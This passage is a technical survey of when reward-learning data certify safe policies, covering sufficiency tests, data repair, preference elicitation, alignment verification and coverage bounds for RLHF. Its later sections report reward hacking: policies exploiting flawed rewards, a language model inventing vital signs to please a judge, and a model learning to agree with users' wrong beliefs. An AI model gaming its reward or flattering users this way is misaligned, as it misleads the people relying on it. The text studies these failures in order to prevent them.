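They first prove this for a smaller set of differences, those between neighbouring corners of the polytope that tie for best under some plausible reward, and then show that these generate all the others. Suppose two neighbouring corners tie in this way and the data do not capture the difference between them. Then some small change in the reward breaks the tie but leaves every measurement the same. The changed reward is still plausible because the set of plausible rewards is open, so the data are not sufficient. Conversely, suppose two plausible rewards agree on every measurement but have different optimal policies. The straight line between them stays inside the set because the set is convex. At some point along the line the optimum changes, and there two neighbouring corners tie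 whose difference the data do not capture.

Suppose that, before any measurement, the first action's reward is known to lie strictly between 0.6 and 1, the second's strictly between 0.4 and 1, and the third's strictly between 0 and 0.5. Only the first two actions can be best, and their occupancy measures differ by (1, −1, 0). Exact labels for these two actions are enough, and so is a single measurement of the difference between their rewards. If the third action's reward could be as high as 0.8, it too could be best, and all three actions would need exact labels.

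With no prior knowledge of the reward, the data must cover every dimension along which policies can differ. For an MDP with 32 states and 4 actions in which every state is reachable, there are 96 such dimensions. The other 32 consist of rewards that give every policy the same return, so they don't need to be measured. But if the data are labels for single state-action pairs, all 128 labels are necessary. Bennouna and colleagues show that without prior knowledge, insufficient data also leave the possible loss unlimited. For any rule that chooses a decision from the measurements, and any amount, some cost vector makes the loss at least that large.

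Many useful plausible sets are not open. For example, if the rewards are known to add up to 1, changing only one of them takes the reward out of the set. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* extends the theorem to such cases by treating known equations as measurements. If the first two rewards in the example are known to add up to 1.5, an exact label for the first action is enough.

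### How hard the check is

The theorem gives an exact condition, but testing it requires knowing which policies are non-dominated. Ye and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for linear programs in general. Computing the number of dimensions that the data must cover is NP-hard, and deciding whether a dataset is sufficient ("global sufficiency") is coNP-hard. It may be easy to prove that a dataset is insufficient by giving two cost vectors that agree on the data and have different optima, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide sufficiency unless P = NP.

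Pointwise sufficiency is a weaker requirement. A dataset is pointwise sufficient at one cost vector if a single decision is optimal for every plausible cost vector that gives the same measurements. This suits someone who has already collected the data and doesn't care what other data might have shown. Even this weaker condition is coNP-hard to decide in general. The proof starts from a known coNP-complete problem, deciding whether a cube lies inside a polytope described by its corners, and builds a linear program in which one particular decision stays optimal exactly when it does.

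The pointwise check takes polynomial time if the corners of the feasible set are non-degenerate and the plausible set is a polytope given by its inequalities. A corner is non-degenerate if it has exactly as many positive entries as there are equations. An MDP has one flow equation for each state, and a deterministic policy's occupancy measure has one positive entry for each state the policy visits. So an MDP meets the condition exactly when every deterministic policy visits every state. A positive starting probability for every state guarantees this.

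In an MDP, the check starts with any reward that fits the data and an optimal policy for that reward. For each action that the policy does not take in a state, a linear program then finds the smallest advantage that the policy's own action could have over it under any reward that fits. With 32 states and 4 actions, the check needs 96 linear programs. If none of the results is negative, the policy is optimal for every reward that fits, so no more data about the reward are needed. The set of rewards that fit can be any polytope, so the check works with intervals and comparisons as well as exact measurements.

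The two-state problem fails the condition because always taking action a never reaches state 1. Suppose a is worth 1, b and d are worth 0, and c is worth between 0 and 1. Always taking a earns 2, and no other policy can earn more than 1, so the data determine the best behaviour. Yet the check fails, because the best action in state 1 depends on the reward for c. When policies can avoid some states, failing the check therefore doesn't show whether the policy is optimal. Passing it still proves that the policy is optimal, since a policy that is optimal in every state is optimal from any start.

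Hardness results for general linear programs don't automatically apply to MDPs, whose polytopes have a special form. In general, global sufficiency is hard to decide even with no data. But with no data, the same rewards remain plausible whichever one is true, so the global and pointwise questions are equivalent for an open convex set. In an MDP where every policy visits every state, solving the 96 linear programs therefore answers both questions.

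The problem really is hard when policies can avoid states. An example adds a new starting state to the one-step problem with rewards xᵢ and −xᵢ. In that state, the system either stops for a fixed reward or moves to one of the n states at random. The reward for stopping is slightly below the most that moving on could be worth if every xᵢ were 1 or −1. Stopping is then best for every plausible reward exactly when the whole numbers cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. Ye and colleagues' proof about the number of dimensions uses shortest-path problems, which closely resemble MDPs, with junctions as states and roads as actions, so that result probably carries over as well.

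Some organisations face the same kind of decision repeatedly, with different rewards each time. For this setting, Ye and colleagues bound how often a set of measurements will fail to be pointwise sufficient on a new case, if their algorithm chose the set using past cases drawn from the same distribution. With 10 relevant dimensions and 10,000 past cases, the failure rate is at most 2.6% with 95% confidence. The result requires non-degenerate corners.

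Determining the best policy exactly is a stricter requirement than keeping regret below a limit. In the labelled example, the data don't determine which of the first two actions is better, but always taking the first loses at most 0.264. If a loss of 0.3 is acceptable, the 50 and 40 labels on those actions are enough. With the same averages, separating the intervals would take about 240 labels on each action. If the two actions were equal in value, no number of labels would separate them, even though the choice between them wouldn't matter.

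The stricter demand, that a policy be optimal for every plausible reward, can still be easier to check than a limit on regret. The coin-tossing example starts in every state with positive probability, so solving polynomially many linear programs is enough to decide whether a deterministic policy meets this demand. Computing how much the coin-tossing policy could lose in the same example is NP-hard. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* lists approximate optimality as an open extension, so that line of work still lacks an equally exact description of the data that keep regret below a chosen limit.

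## Repairing data that fail the test

A failed test produces a witness that shows where the data are too sparse. The three-action problem has true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, data weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a regret limit of 0.5. Its safety threshold is 0.1, so an error budget of 0.12 fails the test. The witness with the smallest error, (1, 0.8, 1), matches the true rewards for the first two actions but overrates the third by 1.

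The obvious repair is to label the third action more often. One extra label changes the counts from 5, 4 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2, which raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.18. A learner that overrates the third action by 1 then has an average error of 0.18, which is over the budget. So the repair works only if the learner stays within the same budget on the new mix of data.

Reducing the budget to below 0.1 would also work, but an analyst can't simply choose a smaller one, because the budget describes how well the learner fits the true reward. Lowering it takes more labels, more careful raters or a better model. If the extra labels all go to the first two actions, the threshold falls too, and the data may still fail.

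A comparison can achieve more than either of these. An answer that puts the first action above the third by some margin rules out the third at any budget. But in longer problems, an answer may exclude one witness and leave another. In the two-state problem, action a stays in state 0, b moves to state 1, c stays there and d returns to state 0. Only a earns a reward, which is 1. The witness with the smallest error raises the reward of b to 1.5, at an average error of 0.15. If someone says that a single use of a is worth at least 0.1 more than a single use of b, this witness is excluded. However, rewards of 1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0 for a, b, c and d are consistent with that answer and make it optimal to move to state 1 and stay there. Their average error is 0.2, which is the new threshold. Comparing whole runs is more effective here. If the person prefers always taking a to each of the two bad policies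 by a margin, neither policy can be optimal under any reward that fits those answers.

Raising the regret limit helps only when the witness leads to a moderately bad policy. With a limit of 0.2 and a budget of 0.09, the three-action data fail because of the second action, whose regret is exactly 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.25 makes them pass. If the failure involves the third action, whose regret is 1, no limit up to 1 helps. A higher limit leaves the data unchanged and only increases the loss that the analyst is willing to accept.

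### The best data weights

How much weight should each action get? If the analyst knows the true reward and has listed the unsafe policies, a linear program gives the answer. The program takes the conditions for a certificate, with the data weights D, the scale κ and the scaled comparison policy λ as unknowns, and imposes them for every unsafe policy π at once. D is the same throughout, and the guaranteed threshold t is made as large as possible:

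```
maximise     t
subject to   D(s,a) ≥ 0  and  Σ D(s,a) = 1
and, for every unsafe policy π:
             λ_π(s,a) ≥ 0  and  κ_π ≥ 0
             Σₐ λ_π(s′,a) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) λ_π(s,a) = κ_π μ(s′)     for every s′
             |κ_π η_π(s,a) − λ_π(s,a)| ≤ D(s,a)                     for every s and a
             R·λ_π − κ_π R·η_π ≥ t
```

With 32 states and 4 actions, each unsafe policy adds 129 unknowns. A list of 1,000 unsafe policies therefore gives a program with about 129,000 unknowns, so the list is again the bottleneck.

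There is also a way to build up the answer from witnesses. A witness with perturbation z has an average error of Σ D(s,a)|z(s,a)|, which is linear in D, so each known witness gives one inequality that says this error must be at least t. The analyst finds the witness with the smallest error for the current weights, adds its inequality, chooses the best weights for the inequalities so far, and repeats. For the three actions this takes two changes of weights:

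| Data weights | Witness with the smallest error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1, 0.8, 1 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 1 (one of several) | 0.5 |

The second row overcorrects for the first witness by putting every label on the third action. The learner can then underrate the other two actions without adding to the weighted error, so the threshold drops to 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 are the best possible. To make the third action look as good as the first, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least 1, and with these weights each unit of error adds 0.5 to the weighted error.

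In the two-state problem, the threshold turns out to be the smallest of four numbers, one for each action. Each number is the data weight times the smallest change in that action's reward that is enough, by itself, to make a bad policy optimal. The best weights make all four products equal:

| Action | Change that is enough by itself | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | lower by 1 | 0.40 |
| b | raise by 1.5 | 0.27 |
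| c | raise by 2 | 0.20 |
| d | raise by 3 | 0.13 |

The threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.4. Together, the bad actions need 60% of the data, and the action whose reward has to change least to do harm needs the most.

These weights are tuned to one regret limit. If the limit in the three-action problem is 0.1, the second action is unsafe too. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 then make the data unsafe at every budget, including zero, because the learner can raise the second action's reward to 1 without adding to the measured error. The best weights for this stricter limit are 5/11, 5/11 and 1/11, with a threshold of 0.09, since an error of 0.2 on either of the first two actions can swap them. Someone who hasn't settled on a limit could choose a compromise such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.4 at the looser limit and 0.04 at the stricter one.

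An analyst can also change D without new data by weighting the labels on rare actions more heavily in the training loss. The mathematics is the same, but a single label with half the weight also contributes half the noise, so the error budget may have to grow. New labels are better when they are available. For example, with confidence intervals instead of an error budget, 14 labels each on the first and third actions would be enough to rule out the third if ratings average 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the third, compared with 98 labels in all for the earlier split.

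### Asking the most useful question next

The best weights depend on the true reward. When nobody knows it, people can ask questions one at a time and choose each based on the answers so far. In a bound query, Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for one state-action pair is at least some number b. They set b to the midpoint of the current interval for that reward, so either answer halves the interval. For respondents who find numbers hard to judge, the question can take the form of a standard gamble, a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery over a better and a worse one.

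Two rules can choose which state-action pair to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the pair with the widest reward interval. "Current solution" first computes the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, along with the adversary's reward and rival policy. It then counts the discounted number of times each policy uses each pair, multiplies the larger count by the width of the pair's interval, and asks about the pair with the highest product. This rule skips pairs that neither policy uses, because asking about them cannot reduce the regret, however uncertain their rewards.

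The three actions with unknown rewards show the difference between the two rules. Their intervals run from 0.681 to 1, from 0.455 to 0.945 and from 0 to 0.589, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.178. The first rule gives a question about the third action, because its interval is the widest. Neither answer changes the regret, because the third action can never be best. The second rule never gives a question about that action. If the adversary's rival is the second action, the question is whether the second action's reward is at least 0.7. The worst-case regret falls to 0.14 if the answer is "yes" and to 0.02 if it is "no".

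Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. With the "current solution" rule, worst-case regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50. Most of the uncertainty about the rewards remained, with the intervals still at 67.8% of their original total length at the end. The "halve largest gap" rule cut them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Under the "current solution" rule, most state-action pairs were never asked about, while a few were asked about up to eight times.

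The saving was greater in a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned about 12% of the pairs. When the same rule used the maximin policy, its questions covered 68% of the pairs. To answer each question in that setting, a server has to run a lengthy optimisation and simulation.

All these answers were correct. A wrong answer would exclude the true reward from its interval, and no later question could correct the error. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work, but they allow the answer "I'm not sure", which they treat as a statement that the reward is close to b.

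Shi and Knox instead ask a person to compare outcomes, and each answer narrows the polytope of feature weights that fit the answers. The method finds a central point of the polytope and a plane through it, and invents two outcomes whose features differ in the direction perpendicular to the plane. The person's choice between them shows which side of the plane the true weights are on, and the method discards the other side. For a trip, one outcome might save a certain number of minutes and the other a certain amount of money.

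The central point can be the analytic centre, which balances the distances to all the faces, or the volumetric centre, which takes more account of volume and may need fewer questions. Either way, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/α), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the starting box and α is the precision wanted. With two features, if each question halves the range of possible ratios between the weights, ten questions reduce that range to about a thousandth of its original size. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well people answer such questions.

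The method shrinks the polytope in every direction, including directions that don't affect which policy is best. For a safety test, it could stop earlier. The analyst can solve the unsafe systems again after each answer and stop asking questions once none of the systems has a solution.

### Choosing the measurements in advance

Sometimes nobody can wait for one answer before asking the next question. A university that hires lecturers may have to send all its interview invitations on the same day. For such cases, Bennouna and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest set of measurements that will determine the best decision, whichever plausible cost vector is true. In reward terms, it works like this:

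1. Choose any plausible reward and find an optimal policy for it.
2. Search for a plausible reward with an optimal policy whose occupancy measure differs from the first in a new direction, meaning one that is not a weighted sum of the directions found so far.
3. Add the new direction to the list and repeat step 2 until no such reward exists.
4. Measure the reward of every state-action pair that has a non-zero entry in some direction on the list.

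Step 2 is the hard part because the reward and its optimal policy are both unknown. The algorithm uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair to express the condition that the policy is optimal for the reward, which gives a mixed-integer program. It also draws a random direction, removes the directions already on the list, and looks for a policy that differs from the first along what remains. If a new direction exists, a random draw will reveal it with probability 1, so the number of successful searches equals the number of directions that matter.

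Bennouna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated employer who hires 20 of 100 candidates. The employer knows each candidate's grades and years of experience, which predict the candidate's value up to a bounded error, and can learn the exact value through an interview. Across four settings with increasing error bounds, the employer needed 8, 24, 31 and 52 interviews. The strongest candidates could always be hired and the weakest rejected without an interview. When a rule allowed at most 8 hires from an experience group, the employer needed 8, 28, 43 and 70 interviews. Restricting the possible decisions can therefore increase the data needed, because it forces comparisons between candidates who would not otherwise have competed.

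To guarantee a good outcome for every plausible reward, the algorithm solves a mixed-integer program in each round. Ye and colleagues avoid these programs by preparing for one reward at a time. Their facet-hit algorithm starts with a reward and its optimal policy. It uses linear programs to check whether any other reward that fits the measurements would make some alternative action better. If so, it moves in a straight line from the first reward to that reward and finds the first comparison to reach a tie. It then measures that difference and checks again.

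A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose that the first action is worth between 0.5 and 1, the second between 0.8 and 1.2, and the third between 0.3 and 0.7. The starting reward is (0.95, 0.85, 0.4), and the check finds that (0.5, 1.2, 0.7) is also plausible. Under that reward, both other actions beat the first. Along the straight line from the starting reward to this one, the first action ties with the second after one-eighth of the distance and with the third after nearly three-quarters. The algorithm therefore measures the difference between the first two actions, which is 0.1 in the first action's favour. The first action must then be worth at least 0.9, and the third is worth at most 0.7, so the first action is best. Measuring the difference between the first and third actions instead would be unnecessary, because the second always beats the third, and it would leave the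 choice between the first two open.

Because the algorithm always takes the first tie, it measures only differences that matter for some decision, and each measurement adds a new direction. The number of measurements therefore never exceeds the number of relevant directions. The algorithm runs in polynomial time when the polytope of decisions has non-degenerate corners and linear inequalities describe the plausible rewards.

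For an organisation that faces many similar cases, the algorithm processes past cases in turn and adds a measurement only when the existing ones are not enough. Call a case hard if it adds something. The bound that Ye and colleagues prove on failures in new cases is tighter when few cases were hard. After n cases, of which h were hard, with probability at least 1 − δ

```
chance that the measurements fail on a new case ≤ (4/n) · (6h + ln(e/δ))
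```

If 4 of 10,000 cases were hard, the chance of failure is at most 1.1%, with 95% confidence. Such a failure does not necessarily cause a large loss.

### Testing a reward that has already been learned

Repairing data is worthwhile if a learner is going to use them. If a learned reward already exists, it may be easier to test that reward, as Brown and colleagues do in *Value Alignment Verification*, which looks for the shortest alignment test that works for any robot.

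The consistent reward set of a policy is the same as the feasible reward set of an expert who follows it. The aligned reward set of a human's reward contains only the rewards whose optimal policies are all also optimal for the human. In the three-action problem, the reward (1, 0.8, 1) is consistent with always taking the first action, but it isn't aligned, because it also makes the third action optimal.

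Strict inequalities require the human's best actions to have higher returns than the inferior ones. Each return is calculated as if the robot follows the human's best policy afterwards, so each inequality is linear in the robot's reward weights. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form the aligned reward polytope. Linear programming removes the inequalities that follow from others, and the remaining ones make up the test. For the three actions, the test checks whether the first has a higher return than the second and whether it has a higher return than the third.

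A robot that fails the test may still be aligned, although passing guarantees alignment. If the true rewards for three actions are 1, 1 and 0, a robot with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 always takes an optimal action, yet it fails because it ranks the second action below the third. The exact test is also stricter than a limit on regret. In the original problem, a learned reward of (0.9, 1, 0) fails even though the loss is only 0.2. Brown and colleagues therefore define approximate alignment, which allows a loss of up to a chosen amount from any state.

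The length of the test depends on what the tester can ask. One question is enough if the robot can report its weights. With k features, the tester can instead work out the weights from at most k reward values. Comparisons of paths also work. If the tester can only watch actions, no finite test is enough for exact verification. For example, a robot that takes the best action 90% of the time in some state still has a 12% chance of taking it in all 20 trials.

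In random grid worlds, the tests based on weights and on comparisons were always right, while those based on actions were approximate. The most accurate action-based test used actions along a few especially informative paths, and it needed fewer questions than a test covering every state where a mistake would be serious. In a driving simulation, the tester had no written reward, so the tests were built from a simulated person's comparisons. The best tests classified every reward correctly, one of them with only six of the 100 comparisons collected. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

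The guarantees require a robot that plans optimally and a reward that is a weighted sum of features known to the human. Another result doesn't need the features, but it requires a tester who can build any environment and see the robot's whole policy there. The tester builds two environments in which the robot can, in every state, either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. Suppose the human's reward for a state is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot should stay there if the gamble reaches the best state with probability 0.55, as in the first environment, and gamble if the probability is 0.65, as in the second. If the robot chooses correctly in every state of both environments, its rescaled reward is within 0.05 of the human's everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.5, it can then lose at most 0.2 in any environment with the same states and rewards.

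If the developer retrains the model on the same data, they have to run the test again on the new reward, whereas a certificate for the data covers both rewards.

### Repairing the reward from feedback

In large problems, nobody can list the unsafe policies or solve for a witness, but training can still reveal a failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such failures to repair the reward. Its method starts with a possibly faulty reward function written by a person and a reference policy that need not be good. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, collects human comparisons between that policy's runs and the reference policy's runs, and fits a correction that it adds to the original reward.

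Different corrections can fit the same comparison. Suppose the faulty reward for three actions is (1, 0.8, 1.2), so the trained policy takes the third action. The reference policy takes the second, which people prefer. The learner could fit this preference by raising the second action's reward to 1.3, which would make the second action optimal, or by lowering the third's to 0.7, which would make the first optimal. The method favours lowering, because its loss function penalises corrections to the preferred run. It also penalises all corrections where the original reward already agreed with people. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

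Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four problems in which the original reward leads to bad behaviour: setting pandemic restrictions, choosing insulin doses, controlling motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In the traffic problem, rewarding high average speed led the controlled cars to block an on-ramp. In all four problems, the final policies beat the reference policy and matched or beat those of every rival method. After two rounds of corrections, the method was well ahead in every problem except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. Each result is an average over three runs. The researchers simulated the preferences because so many expert judgements would have cost too much.

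The method also guarantees that if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee rests on strong assumptions: people judge runs by regret and never make mistakes, they compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. It is much weaker than a certificate, since a different reward that fits the same comparisons might still lead to a bad policy. Even the corrected reward may have errors that training has not yet exposed. In the insulin problem, the policy eventually got worse when trained on this reward for longer than in the method itself.

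### The cost of data on bad actions

Most of these repairs need data on actions that nobody wants the system to take. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help. If one label in a thousand concerns the third action, its weight stays at 0.001 and the threshold doesn't change as the dataset grows. Rare situations cause the same difficulty when measurements come from past cases. Ye and colleagues construct a problem in which each rare type of case reveals a different relevant direction. With 10 directions and 112 past cases, their algorithm's measurements have at least a 50% chance of failing on more than 1% of new cases.

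Deliberately collecting data can do harm if someone has to take an action in order to judge it. The linear program for the best weights can include this harm. The threshold only has to exceed the budget, so there is no need to maximise it. For a budget of 0.12 in the three-action problem, 13 of 100 labels on the third action are enough, provided that at least 9 are on the first. The weights with the highest threshold require 50 labels on the third action.

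When the data come from running a policy, the weights must also satisfy the flow equations, which are linear too. In the two-state problem, this reduces the highest possible threshold from 0.4 to 1/3. The policy that achieves it takes the bad action b more than half the time in state 0 and has a normalised regret of 2/3. For data-collecting policies with regret up to 2/3, the highest possible threshold is exactly half the policy's regret, so certifying a budget of 0.12 requires a policy with a regret of more than 0.24.

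Asking people about hypothetical actions avoids the harm. Regan and Boutilier allow questions about any state-action pair, even one the system has never visited, and Shi and Knox invent both of the outcomes they ask about. But people may judge unfamiliar outcomes badly. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the invented outcomes closer to familiar ones, but judgments of unfamiliar outcomes are often the ones a safety test needs most. Using a simulator, when one exists, also avoids the harm. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues has to run each faulty policy to produce outcomes to compare, which is acceptable with simulated patients but would not be with real ones.

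## Applying the test to large models

A test that treats the reward as a table needs one unknown for each pair of state and action. That table is far too large for a language model. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens to each prompt.

A neural network of any size gives each prompt and response a number, so every reward it can compute is also a possible table. If no table that fits the data makes an unsafe policy optimal, no network that fits the data does either. The converse fails, because a table that fits the data and makes an unsafe policy optimal may be one that no network would learn, such as a reward that is right about everything except one strange sentence.

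The implication rarely helps in practice. An error budget doesn't limit the rewards given to unlabelled responses, and nearly all responses are unlabelled. A reward table can therefore give some terrible response the highest reward for every prompt without adding to the measured error, so the safety threshold is 0. A useful certificate needs an assumption about how the learned reward extends from labelled responses to unlabelled ones.

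### Rewards built from features

The simplest assumption is that the learned reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual reward model as a language model with its output layer replaced by one that turns the model's internal summary of the text into a score. The summary has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. If training leaves the summary fixed, the weights on those numbers are the only unknowns in the reward.

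The data system is then no longer than the dataset. The condition that a bad response b is optimal for a prompt x is also linear in the weights w, where φ(x,y) holds the features of response y:

```
w·φ(x,b) ≥ w·φ(x,y)     for every other response y
```

There are far too many of these inequalities to write down, but a certificate needs only enough of them to contradict the data, because adding the rest can't remove the contradiction. An analyst can generate 1,000 good responses and require the bad response to beat only those. If the resulting system of inequalities has no solution, the bad response can never be optimal. If it has a solution, that solution is only a candidate witness, because a response left out may score higher than the bad one. The bad responses can't all be listed either, so the test covers only those the analyst thought of, unless the model picks from a fixed menu.

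Features can greatly raise the threshold. In the three-action problem, the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, the data weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the regret limit is 0.5. With a free table, the threshold is 0.1. If the learner's only feature is quality, with values 1, 0.8 and 0, it can make the third action optimal only by setting that feature's weight to zero or below, and the threshold rises to 0.82.

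That certificate holds only for rewards in the class. Liu, Shi and Sun note that developers normally train the whole reward model. This changes the internal summary too, so a certificate for the fixed summary does not cover the trained model.

Too few features cause a different failure. Suppose there is one feature, and an expert picks an action where it equals 0.5 over actions where it equals 0 and 1. A positive weight would favour 1 and a negative weight would favour 0, so the weight must be zero. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves more generally that if at every step no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives, the only linear reward that fits is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so the wrong features make the data fail the test.

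### Learning the feasible set when there are many states

Lazzati and colleagues also study how much data it takes to estimate the feasible reward set in linear MDPs, where both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Even with this structure, the number of samples of the expert's behaviour must grow in proportion to the number of states. This holds when the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask what the expert does in any state. Estimating the whole set is therefore infeasible when there are too many states to query.

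The obstacle disappears if the expert's policy is already known, for instance because the expert is a program. The number of exploratory runs then does not depend on the number of states. Up to logarithmic factors, it grows with d² and H⁵, where d is the number of features and H is the run length.

When the policy is unknown, Lazzati and colleagues evaluate one reward at a time instead of working with the whole set. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates how far the expert falls short of optimal under a given reward and accepts the reward if the shortfall is small enough. In linear MDPs, the amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm can check a proposed witness against demonstrations, but a certificate has to cover every reward that fits them.

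Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues adapted their linear program for imperfect demonstrators to neural networks by turning each constraint into a penalty in the training loss. They tested this version on arithmetic problems that require five tools, with demonstrators who each knew how to use one tool and made dummy calls for the others. The learner, a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for a maximum-entropy method and 50% for a constant reward.

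The penalised version gives no certificate, because training can end with constraints still violated and the Bellman penalty applies only to states and actions in the data. Failing to reach a low loss also does not show that no other network could reach one. An analyst can still use training to look for witnesses, by fitting a reward model to the data while pushing it to score a chosen bad response above good ones. If the model still fits the data, it is a candidate witness that the architecture can represent.

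### Training with a penalty

So far the policy has maximised the learned reward alone. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, or reference policy, is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, divided by a number β. A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure to optimise. For a one-step decision the best policy is

```
π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(β R̂(a)) / (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1)
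```

Every action that the reference policy sometimes takes keeps a positive probability. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes the same effect for a penalty based on entropy, a measure of randomness.

For one fixed policy, the optimality conditions are still linear in the reward. The rewards that make π optimal are exactly

```
R̂(s,a) = f(s) − γ Σ τ(s′|s,a) f(s′) + (1/β) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )
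```

where f can be any numbers, one per state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the version with an entropy penalty, which lacks π_ref. These are equations, whereas a policy trained without a penalty gives only inequalities. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, a greedy policy reveals only which action is best, while a penalised one also reveals by how much. A linear program can still find the smallest error that makes a given policy optimal.

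But the optimum is usually away from the corners of the polytope, so there is no longer a finite list of policies to try. In the three-action problem, every mixture with a true return of 0.5 or less is unsafe, and each one is optimal for different rewards. The alternative is to put the formula for the best policy into the regret condition. If the reference probabilities equal the data weights, the trained policy is unsafe when

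```
0.25 exp(β R̂₁) + 0.12 exp(β R̂₂) ≤ 0.05 exp(β R̂₃)
```

The first coefficient is the reference probability 0.5 times 0.5, the amount by which the first action's true reward exceeds the unsafe return. The others follow in the same way. Only one action is worse than the unsafe return, so dividing by its exponential gives a convex condition that standard solvers can handle. With several such actions, the set of unsafe rewards is generally not convex. For this example the thresholds are:

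| β | Regret after training on the true reward | Safety threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.194 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.108 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0.100 |

A stronger penalty tolerates a worse reward model, and the price is some regret even when the reward model is perfect.

The penalised score, which is the learned return minus the penalty, can also serve as a guarantee. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) describes a set of changes to the reward for which the policy's return never falls below that score. For one-step decisions, a standard inequality extends this to any perturbation z = R̂ − R:

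```
true return ≥ penalised score − (1/β) log Σ π_ref(a) exp(β z(a))
```

Suppose the learned reward is exact except on outputs with a total reference probability of p. Overrating those outputs by up to ln(1/p)/β lowers the guarantee by at most ln(2)/β. For example, if p is one in a million and β = 5, overrating them by 2.8 lowers the guarantee by at most 0.14. Beyond that point, each unit of overrating lowers the guarantee by nearly one unit.

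### A bound from coverage

This guarantee requires knowing the perturbation on every output. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, replace it with an average that labels can estimate. They measure regret as the loss in penalised true return compared with training on the true reward, and prove that

```
regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of R̂ − R on the labelled distribution
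```

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under a trained policy and its probability in the labelled distribution. This maximum must include the policies that training would produce from every mixture of the learned and true rewards. The factor plays the same role as the coverage ratio in small MDPs, but a constant offset in the learned reward does not change the variance.

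For the learned reward (1, 0.8, 1) in the three-action problem with β = 5, the variance is 0.09 and the coverage factor is 1.54, so the bound is 0.35. The actual regret is 0.11.

Nobody can compute the coverage factor for a language model, because it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the final learned reward both lie within a certain distance of the current one, which they say typically cannot be verified. Under this assumption, they find the best distribution from which to draw outputs for labeling, called the envelope. It weights each output by the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance could give it. One way to sample from the envelope is to train a policy on the current reward, draw outputs from that policy and discard some of the common ones.

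In a simplified problem with K bad outputs that share a small probability p, finding the errors by labelling samples from the original model takes on the order of (K/p) log K labels. Using the envelope takes on the order of K log K labels, which no method can improve on.

In the largest experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a second model, the judge, scored them for completeness. The judge gave credit for invented vital signs. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, then trained Qwen3-4B on the corrected judge's scores. When the eight notes came from the original Qwen3-4B, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they came from the envelope, it fell to 1.0%. The reference labels came from a stronger language model, not from physicians, so the result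 depends on that model's judgment.

In a second experiment, the model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model originally gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's own answers, the rate was still above 33%, whereas the same number of labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for each of the 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, but more than 14,000 from the model.

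### Pessimistic scores

Another substitute lowers the learned reward wherever it may be unreliable. If the lowered score never exceeds the true reward, the chosen response's score is a guaranteed minimum for its true reward. Confidence intervals can provide such scores when there are only a few actions. For language models, researchers have to estimate unreliability in some other way.

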